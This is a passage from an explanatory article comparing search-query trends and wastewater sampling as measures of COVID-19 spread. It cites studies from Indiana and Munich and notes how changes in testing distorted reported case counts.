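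Cuff and colleagues then used each series to predict reported cases, extending the predictions nine months beyond the data used for fitting, into the Omicron waves. Over the whole period, predictions from searches for "COVID symptoms" correlated with reported cases at 0.68, compared with 0.27 for those from wastewater. But the relationship between searches and cases changed over time, so a formula fitted in the first year gave misleading case numbers later.

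*Wastewater Surveillance for Group A Streptococcus pyogenes in a Small City*, a study from Indiana, found a similar pattern. The correlation between its wastewater readings for the coronavirus and statewide searches for "COVID" was 0.36, compared with 0.50 for "influenza" and 0.61 for strep throat, which gets far less news coverage. Comparing one small city's sewage with a whole state's searches is crude, but the same mismatch applies to all three diseases.

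The longest record comes from Munich. *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking* (Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,100 sewage samples from April 2020 to April 2025 with searches for "corona" in Bavaria. Between the first and second lockdowns, virus levels at four of six sites had a correlation of about 0.8 with searches. Virus levels rose at the same time as searches or up to three days earlier. The correlation weakened at all sites in every later period.

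The early match is based on little data, because the virus was rare in the samples until September 2020 and the period therefore contains little more than one rise. The choice of search term also matters, because people type "corona" to read the news. Searches for a symptom might have kept matching for longer.

Over the same five years, Munich's official case count became a less reliable measure of the epidemic. While testing was mandatory in some settings, the ratio of virus in the sewage to reported cases stayed near its baseline. After those rules ended in March 2023, the ratio climbed because sewage still contained virus from infections that laboratories no longer detected. It fell in the cold months, when more sick people went to a doctor and got tested, and rose again each spring and summer. A model trained on cases reported after March 2023 would have learned the seasonal pattern in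 testing along with the one in the disease.

Wastewater has since become the more complete record in the United States. According to *Mapping the Surveillance Data Infrastructure in the U.S.*, the CDC's programme now samples almost 1,300 sites across all 50 states. Researchers could score a search-based nowcast against these measurements, which do not depend on people choosing to get tested.
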